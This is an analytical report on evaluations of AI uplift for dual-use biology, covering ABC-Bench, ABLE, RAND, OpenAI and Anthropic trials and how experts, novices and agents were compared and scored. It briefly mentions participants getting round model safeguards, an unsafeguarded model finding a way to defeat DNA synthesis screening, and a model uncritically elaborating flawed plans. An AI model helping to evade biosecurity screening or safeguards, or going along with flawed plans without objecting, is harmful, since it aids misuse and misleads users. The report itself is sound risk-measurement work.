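The researchers required every baseliner to have a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent experience in industry, as well as at least a year of practical molecular biology and two years of programming in Python. The baseliners spent 175 hours on the tasks in total. To check that none of them used AI, the researchers took screenshots of their work and compared their submissions with answers from models. Eight models then attempted each task ten times.

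| Task | Experts | Experts' mean | Range of agents' means | Models with a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 |
| Getting past suppliers' checks | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 |

Every agent with a score beat the experts' average on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest agent score on the fragment task, but it still scored more than twice the experts' average. On the robot task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a perfect program every time.

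The experts' scores varied widely, which the averages don't show. On the fragment task, the published mean and percentiles imply that about seven of the twelve experts scored zero or close to it, four scored about 0.75, and one got everything right. Liu and colleagues emphasise that every agent beat the median expert, who scored almost nothing on this task. Three of the eight agents did no better than the top five experts. The results are strong evidence that agents can do the task, but weaker evidence that they do it better than a competent specialist.

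Some of the experts' errors were biological, such as discarding suitable options too early, and others were mistakes in the logic of their programs. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a summary of the study for a wider audience, experts fell behind most consistently on coding.

The agents did best on tasks with published instructions. Standard methods for joining DNA are in the literature, and the robot's programming interface is publicly documented. The agents did worst on the dual-use task of getting past suppliers' checks, for which Liu and colleagues know of no published procedure. They conclude that models apply established methods at expert level but are weaker at solving new problems. The experts, however, scored about the same on this unfamiliar problem (0.22) as on the well-documented robot task (0.20), perhaps because their difficulty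 with code cancelled out the advantage of having instructions.

SecureBio suggests that the dual-use task may be the more relevant measure for biosecurity, because it demands creativity and because people were most competitive on it. This is reasonable, but the problem with coding applies here too, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert would not normally approach the task by writing a program. Four of the eight models also have no score on the task because they refused all or nearly all attempts, so the range in the table omits several of the strongest models.

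### Why the order changes in ABLE

Cai and colleagues published ABLE in September 2026. Its results are more mixed than those from ABC-Bench, which alone might suggest that agents now beat experts at any computer-based task. Eleven experts in protein design or related fields, with a doctorate or at least five years of equivalent experience, completed three of ABLE's nine tasks. They wrote a plan for the whole workflow, ran the design software to produce a new protein variant, and chose the most promising variants from a set of computer predictions.

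| Task | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Best other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the workflow | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 (GPT-OSS 120B) |
| Running the design software | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.48 (Kimi K2) |
| Choosing the best variants | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.78 (Grok 4) |

The best agents scored well above the experts on planning and on choosing variants. On running the software, the experts tied with Claude Sonnet 4 and outscored all the other agents, most by a wide margin.

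Cai and colleagues attribute this change of order to the skills involved. A good plan draws on wide knowledge of the literature, and choosing variants means combining theory with numerical outputs. Language models are good at bringing such material together quickly. Running specialised software depends more on practice with similar tools, and experts with that practice scored higher than those without it.

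The scoring also explains part of the planning result. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the agents' plans, including its own. The comparison with experts covers only whether a plan included the main steps. Cai and colleagues left out seven further criteria for technical details because the experts often didn't have time to write such details down in the hour they had. The agents did badly on these criteria, and on three of them no agent averaged above 0.40. So the agents were better than experts at listing the main steps, but a plan that someone could follow also needs the technical details.

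The agents' advantage over the experts in choosing variants looks larger if only perfect answers count. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a perfect answer in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3 Pro in six, while about 30% of the experts did.

The experts' lead on the software task is less secure than the averages suggest. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 0.48 and 0.29, but both often stopped before finishing. In the runs they completed, they averaged 0.96 and 0.97, above the experts' average. These figures are rough because they come from only five and three runs, but they suggest that the agents' low scores were often due to stopping early, which a user can deal with by restarting the agent. Anyone who wanted to rule out a danger because agents trail experts at this step would need to account for the higher figures.

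The results also leave out many of the most capable models. Seven of the fifteen models that Cai and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, refused every task. SecureBio later found that GPT-5.6 Sol matched or outperformed every earlier model on each ABLE task it attempted, though it refused the highest-level planning.

### Is outscoring experts the same as doing their job?

Critics of the expert comparison who accept all of these scores can still object that an expert's job involves much more than benchmark tasks. Both teams favoured tasks that a computer program could grade. Experts also decide which problems are worth pursuing, notice when a result looks wrong, obtain materials and equipment, and work at the bench. In ABLE, the agents received software that was already installed and configured, though setting it up is often laborious. Because each step began from correct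 inputs, Cai and colleagues cannot fully tell whether an agent working alone would have spent hours on a misguided approach.

A high score also implies less about an agent's other abilities than it does about a person's. GPT-OSS 120B produced the most complete plans in ABLE, but when asked to run the software, it refused in most attempts and scored zero in the rest. A protein designer who wrote the best plan in a group could probably carry out at least some of it. Human skills tend to come together, so an employer can judge an expert from a sample of their work, but the same inference is unsafe for agents.

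SecureBio's experience with recent models supports the objection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. The organisation's biologists found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, but that "human input remained necessary" because of limits in its judgement and perspective. Three of them spent about 22 hours talking with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, and its research ideas impressed them. But it also drew a false conclusion from a paper, one that a novice would probably have believed, and defended it until the biologists pointed out the error.

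High scores on the dual-use task can also mislead because the scoring does not consider how inconvenient a method is to carry out. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards set a new record on the task by reliably finding a known method that defeats a commercial screening program. SecureBio judged that the method would be inconvenient for a malicious person to use. An expert asked to solve the real problem would have taken that inconvenience into account.

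Liu and colleagues concede much of this. They say their most important limitation is that an agent can largely complete the tasks by writing code. They also think their experts could have done better with familiar tools and feedback between tasks, and they note that researchers disagree on who counts as an expert. They still maintain that models already match or exceed many members of "a group expected to do well", and that claim fits the data.

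The study's broader conclusion, that agents are lowering the expertise barrier for misuse, needs careful interpretation. According to SecureBio's summary of the study, the tasks cover a small part of what an attack would require, many technical and logistical barriers lie outside the tests, and the findings do not show that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for developing bioweapons. The conclusion is consistent with that summary if the barrier is the expertise needed for particular steps, and the scores do not support a broader claim.

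A better reply to the objection is that an agent can be dangerous if it does only the parts of an expert's job that its user cannot. For someone who can manage every step but one, an agent that performs that step at expert level removes the last obstacle, even if its judgement is poor elsewhere. But this reply gives up part of the original argument, because the danger then depends heavily on who the user is and which steps they cannot do.

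How much the comparison with experts matters depends partly on who writes the agents' instructions. Liu and colleagues removed biological information from the agents' prompts if a non-expert could not readily have found it, so the agents' scores on ABC-Bench give some indication of what a non-expert might obtain. But they also revised the prompts repeatedly to get the best performance, which an ordinary user might not manage. In ABLE, the researchers divided the workflow into steps and supplied technical details that the agents' own plans often lacked. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a novice relying on an agent's plan might not have those details.

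The scores in Zhang and colleagues' trial can be compared only roughly with those of the PhD-level experts, because its novices used older models and the two studies may not have scored the tasks identically. The novices with AI scored more than twice the experts' mean on the fragment task but zero on the dual-use task. With the models of 2025, novices could apparently get expert-level work out of AI on the well-documented fragment task but not on the unfamiliar dual-use task.

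## The case for measuring what AI adds to trained people

An agent that performs the one step its user cannot do is most useful to someone who can do the rest, such as a biologist from a neighbouring field or a science graduate with some laboratory experience. Researchers who prioritise trained people want to know how much AI adds for users like these. They expect novices to be the last group to gain a dangerous ability from AI, so a trial with novices would give a late warning.

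### Why trained people might gain first

Trained users know what to ask for and have some chance of noticing a wrong answer. SecureBio's biologists caught GPT-5.5 misreading a paper, a mistake that a novice would probably have accepted. Trained users can also act on a good answer. OpenAI concluded from its 2024 study that dangerous information is easy to find online, and that people are more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access or expertise. If so, better information mainly helps people who already have the skills to use it.

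An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose a task takes 100 units of ability, and a novice has 20, a biology student 50 and a biologist from another field 80. If AI adds the same amount to everyone's ability, the biologist can do the task once it adds 20 units, the student once it adds 50 and the novice once it adds 80. A developer that tested only novices and counted only completed tasks would see no benefit from AI until long after the biologist could do the task. Partial credit would shorten the delay, because the novice's score would rise from 20 to 40 as soon as AI added 20 units.

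The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate training in science, yet its attempts to use biological weapons failed. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) attributes the failure to a lack of understanding of the bacterium involved. A language model might fill a gap like that in the knowledge of otherwise capable people.

### Why they might matter less

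The first objection, and the main argument for studying novices, is that few people are trained. Suppose a country of 300 million people has 200,000 biologists with doctorates, who are as likely as anyone else to attempt an attack. For AI to add as many successful attacks by biologists as by everyone else, it would have to raise each biologist's chance of success by about 1,500 times as many percentage points as it raises each other person's.

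That calculation does not address the argument about timing. Until AI raises novices' chance of success, trained people account for all the added danger. The numbers are also less lopsided if "trained" includes everyone with a science degree, not only people with doctorates.

Leading specialists may have little to gain from AI, because they can already do the work. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior researcher at an American biodefence laboratory, who had no help from a language model. In the simple model, someone who already has 100 units of ability might work faster with AI but could not do anything new. People just short of the ability a task requires gain the most.

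The model also assumes that AI adds to what the user can do. If users hand the work over instead, the result depends only on how good the AI is. An AI with 60 units of ability would lift the novice and the student to 60 and do nothing for the biologist. Nobody could complete the task until the AI reached 100, and then all three could. Whether trained people gain first therefore depends on whether AI adds to its users' knowledge or replaces it, which only trials can show.

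### RAND's teams

The first substantial trials came from RAND and OpenAI in early 2024 and used models from 2023. Current models are far stronger, so the results are weak evidence of how much AI helps now, but arguments about who benefits from AI help still usually start with these two studies.

Mouton and colleagues at RAND asked teams of three to play malicious groups planning a large biological attack. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. The researchers suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. Twelve such teams took part, three for each of four fictional scenarios. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models, A or B.

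Four biology specialists and four security specialists rated the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers took the geometric mean of the two ratings (the square root of their product), so that a plan with a serious weakness in either respect scored low.

Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and none of the plans scored in the range the researchers called satisfactory. But twelve teams are too few to rule out a useful gain. The 95% interval calculated from the published team scores runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8.

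Refusals probably explain part of the result. RAND left the models' safeguards on, although it gave the teams advice on getting round them. Model A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary search, which the researchers think is probably why they scored so close to the internet-only teams. Model B answered more readily, but its users lost time getting it to answer and checking what it said. The trial therefore measured how much these models helped people with safeguards on, which may be much less than they could have helped without them.

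Three extra teams with different backgrounds all had AI. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all fifteen. No team with this background worked without AI, so AI may have improved these plans a great deal or not at all. The low scores therefore don't show that people need training to benefit from AI.

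The third extra team knew language models well but lacked biological or operational experience, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest in the study. This result counts against the view that training is decisive. The score is somewhat inflated, because only four specialists rated the plan and they skipped the joint discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. After studying the chat logs and consulting the team, the researchers attributed its success mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature rather than to the model. They conclude that a team's composition appears to have mattered more than its access to AI.

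### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. Its 50 experts had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and its 50 students had taken at least one university course in biology. The company randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to have GPT-4 as well. Participants had up to five hours for five written research tasks, and the typical participant took about three hours. Outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had GPT-4.

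| Mean gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (the answer includes the key steps) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (it includes the necessary detail) | +0.82 | +0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The company notes that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone. It also suspects that answers written with AI seemed more complete partly because language models write at length, while people using search do not always record every detail they find. GPT-4 did not make either group faster.

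OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and gave the students the standard version, which sometimes refused. A text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', including a few technical errors that looked like refusals. A second count, with GPT-4 as the judge, found a smaller difference, with 28 affected answers among the students and 17 among the experts. The students also spent time trying to get around the safeguards, and their results reflect that lost time.

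In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) warned against treating either study as conclusive and thought both were more useful for shaping future research.

### Did the experts gain more?

OpenAI's figures are the main evidence that experts gain more from AI than students do. Measured in points, experts gained 3.5 times as much as students in accuracy and twice as much in completeness.

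The experts' accuracy probably also rose by a larger percentage than the students'. The exception would be if the experts had started with more than 3.5 times the students' score, which is unlikely because students with GPT-4 matched experts without it on two of the five tasks.

The gap between the experts' gain and the students' gain could be due to chance. Suppose the experts' gain of 0.88 points in accuracy has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.5 points. That is about the largest standard error at which the gain would count as significant, even without a correction. If the students' gain has the same standard error, the gap of 0.63 points between the groups has a standard error of about 0.7. Even if both groups' standard errors were half as large, the gap would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

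The experts used a model without the safeguards in the students' model, so their larger gain could come from their training, the missing safeguards or both. A larger study with the same design would not separate these explanations. OpenAI gave a different reason for not drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of the groups. Its students were more educated and experienced than it had expected, with a median age of 25, so they may not represent students in general.

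In one study, experts gained more from AI than students did on average, but the study can't show that training caused the difference.

### Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists

The Mythos Preview trial is one of a series in which Anthropic has had PhD-level biologists write virology protocols. The company gives them versions of its models without the usual safeguards, so refusals should affect the results much less than they did at RAND. Deloitte, a consulting firm, designed the trial and the scoring for the models up to Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports the following results in the system card for that model. The internet-only scores and the differences are calculated from its published ratios.

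| Model | Mean score with AI | Internet only | Difference | Ratio | Critical failures with AI, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | +0.10 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | +0.22 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | +0.33 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Some of the improvement in raw scores between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 comes from extra time. Participants had two days in the earlier trial and four in the later one, and the internet-only group also did better in the later trial. Anthropic therefore calculates each ratio against the control group from the same trial.

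The Opus 4.5 trial compared ten biologists who had AI with eleven who didn't, and gave each up to 16 hours. The AI group's average score was 1.97 times the control group's, just under the ratio of 2.0 that Anthropic had named in advance as an important signal. With groups this small, the difference between 1.97 and 2.0 is uninformative. The ratio would have been 2.0 if the control group had averaged 0.334 instead of 0.339.

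Anthropic did not take the result as evidence that biologists with Opus 4.5 could succeed at the procedure. It reasoned that even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, and that written protocols may poorly predict what happens in a laboratory.

Whether these biologists or novices seem to gain more from AI also depends on whether the gain is expressed as a ratio or in points. In the trial with 57 novices, AI multiplied adjusted accuracy by about 3.4, a larger ratio than the biologists'. In points, the biologists using Opus 4.5 gained more, about 33 compared with about 12 for the novices. Neither comparison is fair, because the tasks, models and scoring all differed, but someone could favor either group by choosing which measure to report.

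In the Mythos Preview trial, participants again had 16 hours. The twelve biologists who used the model reportedly averaged 0.64 on the scoring rubric, compared with 0.37 for the six who had only the internet. The ratio would be about 1.7, lower than for Opus 4.5, even though protocols written with the newer model contained fewer critical failures. A control group of six can easily cause such a reversal, because one person scoring 0.18 higher is enough to raise its average from 0.34 to 0.37.

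None of the protocols written with Mythos Preview was complete. The best had two critical failures, as did the best protocol written with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concludes overall from its tests with people that the model is "a powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities" but cannot yet replace an expert's judgement.

### Does AI add to training or replace it?

The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote on its own averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 averaged by biologists who used it. All five scored at least as high as the median biologist using the model. The comparison is imperfect because the agent had more tools than the biologists. Still, if a doctorate made people much better at questioning the model and correcting its mistakes, the biologists should have done better than the model alone. On this task, AI seems to have replaced its users' knowledge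 more than it added to it. If that is typical, the case for expecting trained people to benefit long before novices do is weaker than it looks.

In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also found cases in which a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model elaborated on it without objecting, apparently without the participant noticing the problem either. The participants had no experience of weapons or biodefence, which suggests that general training in biology does not protect people from errors in a specialised area.

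Specialists did better when Anthropic had more than a dozen experts, with backgrounds such as virology and weapons defence, work through similar scenarios with the model. Most produced a plan they thought had only narrow gaps. This fits the idea that AI helps people more when they already know more. However, the exercise had no control group, and Anthropic accepts that experts can already find credible routes to catastrophic harm, so their plans may have been better because of their own expertise rather than the model's help.

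The experts' ratings of the model's help are more informative. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, meaning it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and none gave it a 4. Several experts independently concluded that the model "helps most where the user knows least". One warned that this impression might be partly an illusion, because people find it harder to recognise errors outside their own field.

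If the impression is correct, a virologist gains less from AI on virology than on an unfamiliar part of the project, such as chemistry or data analysis. Trained people working outside their speciality, like the participants in Anthropic's protocol trials, would then be the most important group to test. Novices, who know the least, could still gain even more whenever they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

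These results predate the current models. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", a stronger statement than it had made about Mythos Preview. The company has since announced further versions, most recently in *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, strongly recommended that Anthropic scale up its evaluations with human participants.

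### No trial yet at the laboratory bench

All of the trials with trained people ended with a written answer, plan or protocol. The published trials in physical laboratories have used novices, and nobody appears to have published one that compares trained biologists with and without AI. This is a serious gap in the evidence for putting trained people first, because their bench skills are one of the main reasons to expect them to benefit sooner. A novice may still fail at the bench with a perfect protocol, which might be all that a biologist needs.

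Experts disagree about how much those skills matter. According to the Opus 4.5 system card, most experts Anthropic surveyed thought tacit knowledge (know-how people gain through practice and rarely write down) was important, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. Anthropic says it has funded longer studies of the question.

Trials with experts are harder to design than trials with novices because experts differ so much. Someone three years past a doctorate and the head of a virology laboratory would both qualify, and in a group of ten, one or two such people can change the result. A crossover trial would address this by having each expert work both with and without AI. The ten novices on the written tests also did both, but in a crossover trial half of the experts would start with AI. The difficult part is finding two tasks that are equally hard but different enough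 that doing one does not help with the other.

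## Whether the people and the agent were fairly compared

The comparison with an agent can be unfair whichever people researchers choose. The experts may have had less practice than their titles suggest, or the task may not have let them show what they knew. The agent may have had different instructions. Researchers also have to decide how to summarise the scores and which attempts to leave out, and those decisions can change whether the people or the agent score higher. Liu and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all published enough detail for a reader to check how much this matters.

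### How practised the experts were

The eleven experts in ABLE all met the same minimum standard, but only seven had hands-on experience with AI tools for protein design. The other four had a background in computational biology without that experience. Cai and colleagues report the two groups separately.

| Task | Experienced experts (7) | Less experienced experts (4) | All experts (11) | Claude Sonnet 4 |
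|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the workflow | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Running the design software | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Choosing the best variants | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Claude Sonnet 4 beat both groups at planning and at choosing variants, so the choice of comparison group does not affect who did better on those tasks. The choice does matter for running the software, where the agent scored 0.14 higher than the less experienced experts, level with the eleven as a whole, and 0.08 lower than the experienced ones.

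The tie depends partly on who was recruited. The researchers preferred candidates with hands-on experience and found seven. If they had recruited four experienced experts and seven less experienced ones, and each group's average had stayed the same, the overall mean would have been 0.80 and Claude Sonnet 4 would have been ahead.

The experienced experts are the right comparison for judging whether the agent could stand in for a practised protein designer. The others give a better idea of what a computational biologist new to these tools can do without AI. Cai and colleagues conclude that AI may lower barriers most for people who know the field but lack hands-on experience. That may be true, but their evidence for it is very limited.

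### What seven people and four people can establish

The less experienced group's mean of 0.72 has a standard error of 0.24, which is larger than the gap between the two groups. Since two of the group's four experts gave perfect answers, the mean and standard error imply that one scored almost nothing and the other three averaged about 0.96. Without that one person, the less experienced experts would have done slightly better than the experienced ones.

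That expert may have struggled because the tool was new, or for an unrelated reason, such as misreading the instructions. If one of the eleven was going to fail regardless of experience, the chance that this person would be among the four was 4 in 11, or 36%, so a gap like the one in the table could easily arise by luck. The groups also differed little in how many experts gave perfect answers: four of the seven experienced experts and two of the other four.

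The experienced group's mean score of 0.94 looks more secure, with a standard error of only 0.03, because none of its seven experts failed badly. But an eighth expert with a score of zero would have lowered the mean to 0.82, below Claude Sonnet 4's score.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks researchers to justify their sample size and state the smallest effect they could have detected. For ABLE's software task, a reader can estimate that effect from the spread of the eleven experts' scores (a standard deviation of about 0.3). A comparison of seven experts with four has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result only if the true gap is about 0.5, or half of the whole scale. To detect a gap of 0.22, the researchers would have needed about 30 experts in each group. These figures are rough because the usual formula assumes that scores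 cluster around their average, and these scores don't.

Extra runs of an agent are fairly cheap compared with experts. With ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4's mean had a standard error of 0.09, three times that of the experienced experts. A hundred runs would have cut it to about 0.03. The agents' scores are also uncertain because the paper gives two sets of them. The main table gives 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.76 for Gemini 3 Pro on this task, while an appendix gives 0.83 and 0.84. Both agents fall between the two groups of experts on either set of numbers, but the order of the agents changes.

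### Whether the task let the experts show what they knew

The experts in ABC-Bench may have been skilled enough but unable to show it, because they had to write code even for the two tasks that biologists normally do with a design tool or by hand.

On the fragment task, the instructions also made the coding harder for people than for agents. Experts had to submit a program that would turn any target sequence into suitable fragments. Agents received a particular sequence and submitted the fragments themselves, so they could check and fix them before submitting. One logic error in an expert's program could spoil everything it produced, which may be why so many experts scored close to zero. The researchers corrected trivial slips such as wrong indentation before scoring, but not faulty logic.

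Experts also had no chance to learn from early mistakes. Liu and colleagues suspect that feedback after the first task would have led some experts to spend less time on background research and more on checking their answers. The researchers worked harder to elicit good performance from the agents than from the experts, and repeatedly revised the agents' instructions.

Low motivation is a less convincing explanation. The flat fee of $200 per task gave experts a reason to hurry, but if their 175 hours include two incomplete submissions that the researchers discarded, they averaged nearly the full five hours allowed per task. At that pace, biologists with doctorates earned about $41 an hour, while Zhang and colleagues paid novices with programming skills $50.

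Some features of the study favoured the experts. The experts worked from an older version of the instructions with more hints about the biology and the method, while the agents' published scores come from a newer version with fewer hints. Liu and colleagues found that hints had helped earlier models, but that later models did better without them. Their software can still run the older version, so it would be easy to test an agent on the instructions the experts received.

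### How far the experts' scores would have to rise

If the format held the experts back, their scores are too low and the agents look more impressive than they should. The size of this bias is unknown, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to change the result.

Seven experts did not get their programs to work on the fragment task and scored close to zero, while four of the others scored 0.75. The experts' mean would have passed the lowest agent score, 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, only if six of the seven had also scored 0.75. The finding that every agent beat the experts' average is therefore fairly robust.

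The finding that every agent beat the median expert depends on very few people's scores. If two of the lower-scoring experts had scored 0.75 instead, the median of the seven would have risen from about zero to 0.75, above the scores of both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4. Several submissions contained coding errors, so it is quite possible that two biologists understood the problem but failed because of their code.

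If a task demands expertise and allows experts to use it, experts should do much better than novices. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices who could program but had no AI averaged 0.17 on the fragment task, compared with 0.33 for the experts in ABC-Bench. The gap of 0.16 is only slightly larger than the standard error of the experts' mean (0.12). The two studies may have used different versions of the task, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the task measured programming at least as much as biology, and that beating the experts' average on it is weaker evidence of biological expertise than it sounds.

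A low expert baseline also affects claims about people using AI, such as the finding that novices with AI scored more than twice the experts' mean on this task. If the experts had been able to use their normal tools, the novices might have matched them or scored lower. The novices' gain from AI does not depend on the experts' scores.

### Twice the mean but only the 58th percentile

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.70 on the fragment task, more than twice the experts' mean of 0.33, but ranked only at the 58th percentile among them. The experts' scores did not cluster around their mean. If they had, an agent with twice that mean would have beaten nearly all of them.

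Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.33, between the seven experts who failed and the five who did well, and no expert scored close to that. It beat only the seven, which put it at the 58th percentile (7 of 12). An agent that scored 0.10 would have had the same percentile, and a perfect agent would have reached only the 92nd because one expert also had a perfect score.

The experts' scores on the dual-use task were similarly lopsided. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.39 and the experts averaged 0.22, but six of the thirteen experts scored at least as high as the model did. The other seven must have scored very low to bring the experts' mean down to 0.22.

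### Mean, median or best expert

A developer that wants to say whether an agent has reached "expert level" has to choose a threshold. The table shows how many agents passed each of three thresholds in ABC-Bench. Where Liu and colleagues did not publish a value, the table gives the range consistent with their means and percentiles.

| Task | Experts' mean | Experts' median | Best expert | Agents above the mean | Agents above the median | Agents above the best expert |
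|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.33 | about 0 | 1.00 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Getting past suppliers' checks | 0.22 | below 0.3 | 0.57 to 0.78 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.20 | below 0.35 | 0.57 to 0.73 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The mean is the expected score of an expert picked at random. It uses everyone's result, and one more success or failure changes it only a little. But when most people either fail or succeed outright, the mean isn't a typical person's score.

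The median is the middle expert's score, which is useful when scores are spread evenly. On the fragment task, it shows only that more than half of the experts failed, so an agent could beat it by getting almost anything right.

The best expert's score is the hardest human score for an agent to beat, and it tends to rise as researchers recruit more people. If one biologist in twelve can do a task perfectly, a group of five has about a 35% chance of including such a person, and a group of thirty has about a 93% chance. A developer could therefore make its model look safer by recruiting more experts.

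None of these bars quite fits the argument that an agent could replace an expert whom someone would otherwise have had to recruit, because that person would want a biologist who could do the job, and seven of the experts could not. The five who succeeded at least partly on the fragment task averaged 0.80. Four of the eight agents scored above that and four below. This average is a higher bar than the mean of all the experts and depends less on one person than the best score does, although five people are still very few.

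The number of attempts also differed, since each expert tried a task once and each agent tried it ten times. Averaging the ten runs is fair, but Cai and colleagues also count an agent as successful at a task if it gave a perfect answer in at least one of them. Gemini 3 Pro meets this standard on the software task, with five perfect runs. Almost any expert with a 50% chance of a perfect answer would also meet it if given ten attempts, since the chance of failing every time would be about one in a thousand. The measure is useful for estimating what someone willing to run an agent ten times might get from it, but it shouldn't be compared with the results of people who had one try.

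### When only one side gets the key paper

On the long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants up to two hours with the main paper but did not give the paper to the models that worked alone. Those models had to search the web for sources, but they consistently found suitable ones, so the disadvantage may have been small.

The instructions also differed. The researchers accidentally left out a section of the last part when they wrote the version for people. That section accounted for three of the part's ten criteria, so they graded people on the other seven and the models on all ten. The effect on the total is probably modest, because the three criteria would be worth 5% of the score if all six parts counted equally and the ten criteria did too. It is unclear whom the mistake helped, because that depends on whether the missing section was easier or harder than the rest.

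A third difference was probably more important. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and the researchers scored every refusal as zero. As a hypothetical example, if two models refused everything and the other two averaged 0.9, the average for all four would be 0.45. Novices, who scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it, would then seem to have beaten the models, even though the two models that attempted the task scored far higher.

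In the study, novices with AI scored higher than the models' average on this task. But the paper and the treatment of refusals both favoured people, so that result is weak evidence about whether novices improve on what a model can do alone. The comparison between novices with and without AI does not have these problems, because both groups received the same paper and the same faulty instructions.

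Researchers can give people and models the same materials. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts and 15 models to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Both sides answered with and without background notes that specialists had compiled. The notes raised the models' accuracy by 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points, with an average of about three. Experts got about 20% of the questions right and the models between 14% and 26%. These scores are close enough that giving the notes to only one side could have changed which side scored higher.

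### Should conditions be identical?

Researchers disagree about whether people and agents should always work under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with people across many abilities, recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and tools. Drawing on ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues would instead let experts use their usual tools and workflows, even if the agents have different ones.

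When people and the agent work under identical conditions, a difference in scores can't be due to a difference in tools. But the same conditions can suit one side better, as the coding format probably did in ABC-Bench. When the aim is to judge risk, the relevant comparison is with what an expert can do in practice, which is a reason to let each side work in whatever way suits it best.

Materials differ from tools because giving someone the right paper does part of the task for them. If one side gets the paper, the other should too. ABC-Bench is a good example. On its robot task, people could look up a manufacturer's manual online, but the agents' web tool could not retrieve it, so Liu and colleagues put a copy where the agents could read it.

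### What to do with refusals

Zhang and colleagues counted these refusals as zero. Liu and colleagues left refusals out, as did Cai and colleagues, and OpenAI published one set of scores that counted refusals as correct. The table shows scores under all three rules on the ABC-Bench fragment task, for the four agents that refused more than a few attempts. The middle column has the published scores, and the other two are calculated using the published refusal rates.

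| Agent | Share refused | Refusals as zero | Refusals left out | Refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

All three Claude models scored more than twice the experts' mean of 0.33 when refusals were left out, but counting refusals as zeros puts Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 roughly level with the experts. The change is larger on the dual-use task, where half of the eight agents would fall below the experts' mean of 0.22, although every agent with a published score beat it. The four that would fall below it refused all or nearly all attempts, so they would score 0.10 at most.

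Leaving out refusals can distort a score even when the goal is to measure what a model can do, because the remaining attempts may not be typical. Each ABC-Bench task comes in several variations, and a model may refuse some more often than others. If it refuses the more suspicious-looking ones and those are also harder, its published score will be too high.

Liu and colleagues may also have counted some failures as refusals. They classed an attempt as a refusal if the agent cited safety concerns and gave no answer or only a partial one, and they used a language model to find such cases in the transcripts. If an agent was stuck and also mentioned safety, its attempt would have been removed, whereas a person who got stuck would have received a low score.

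### What to do with unfinished attempts

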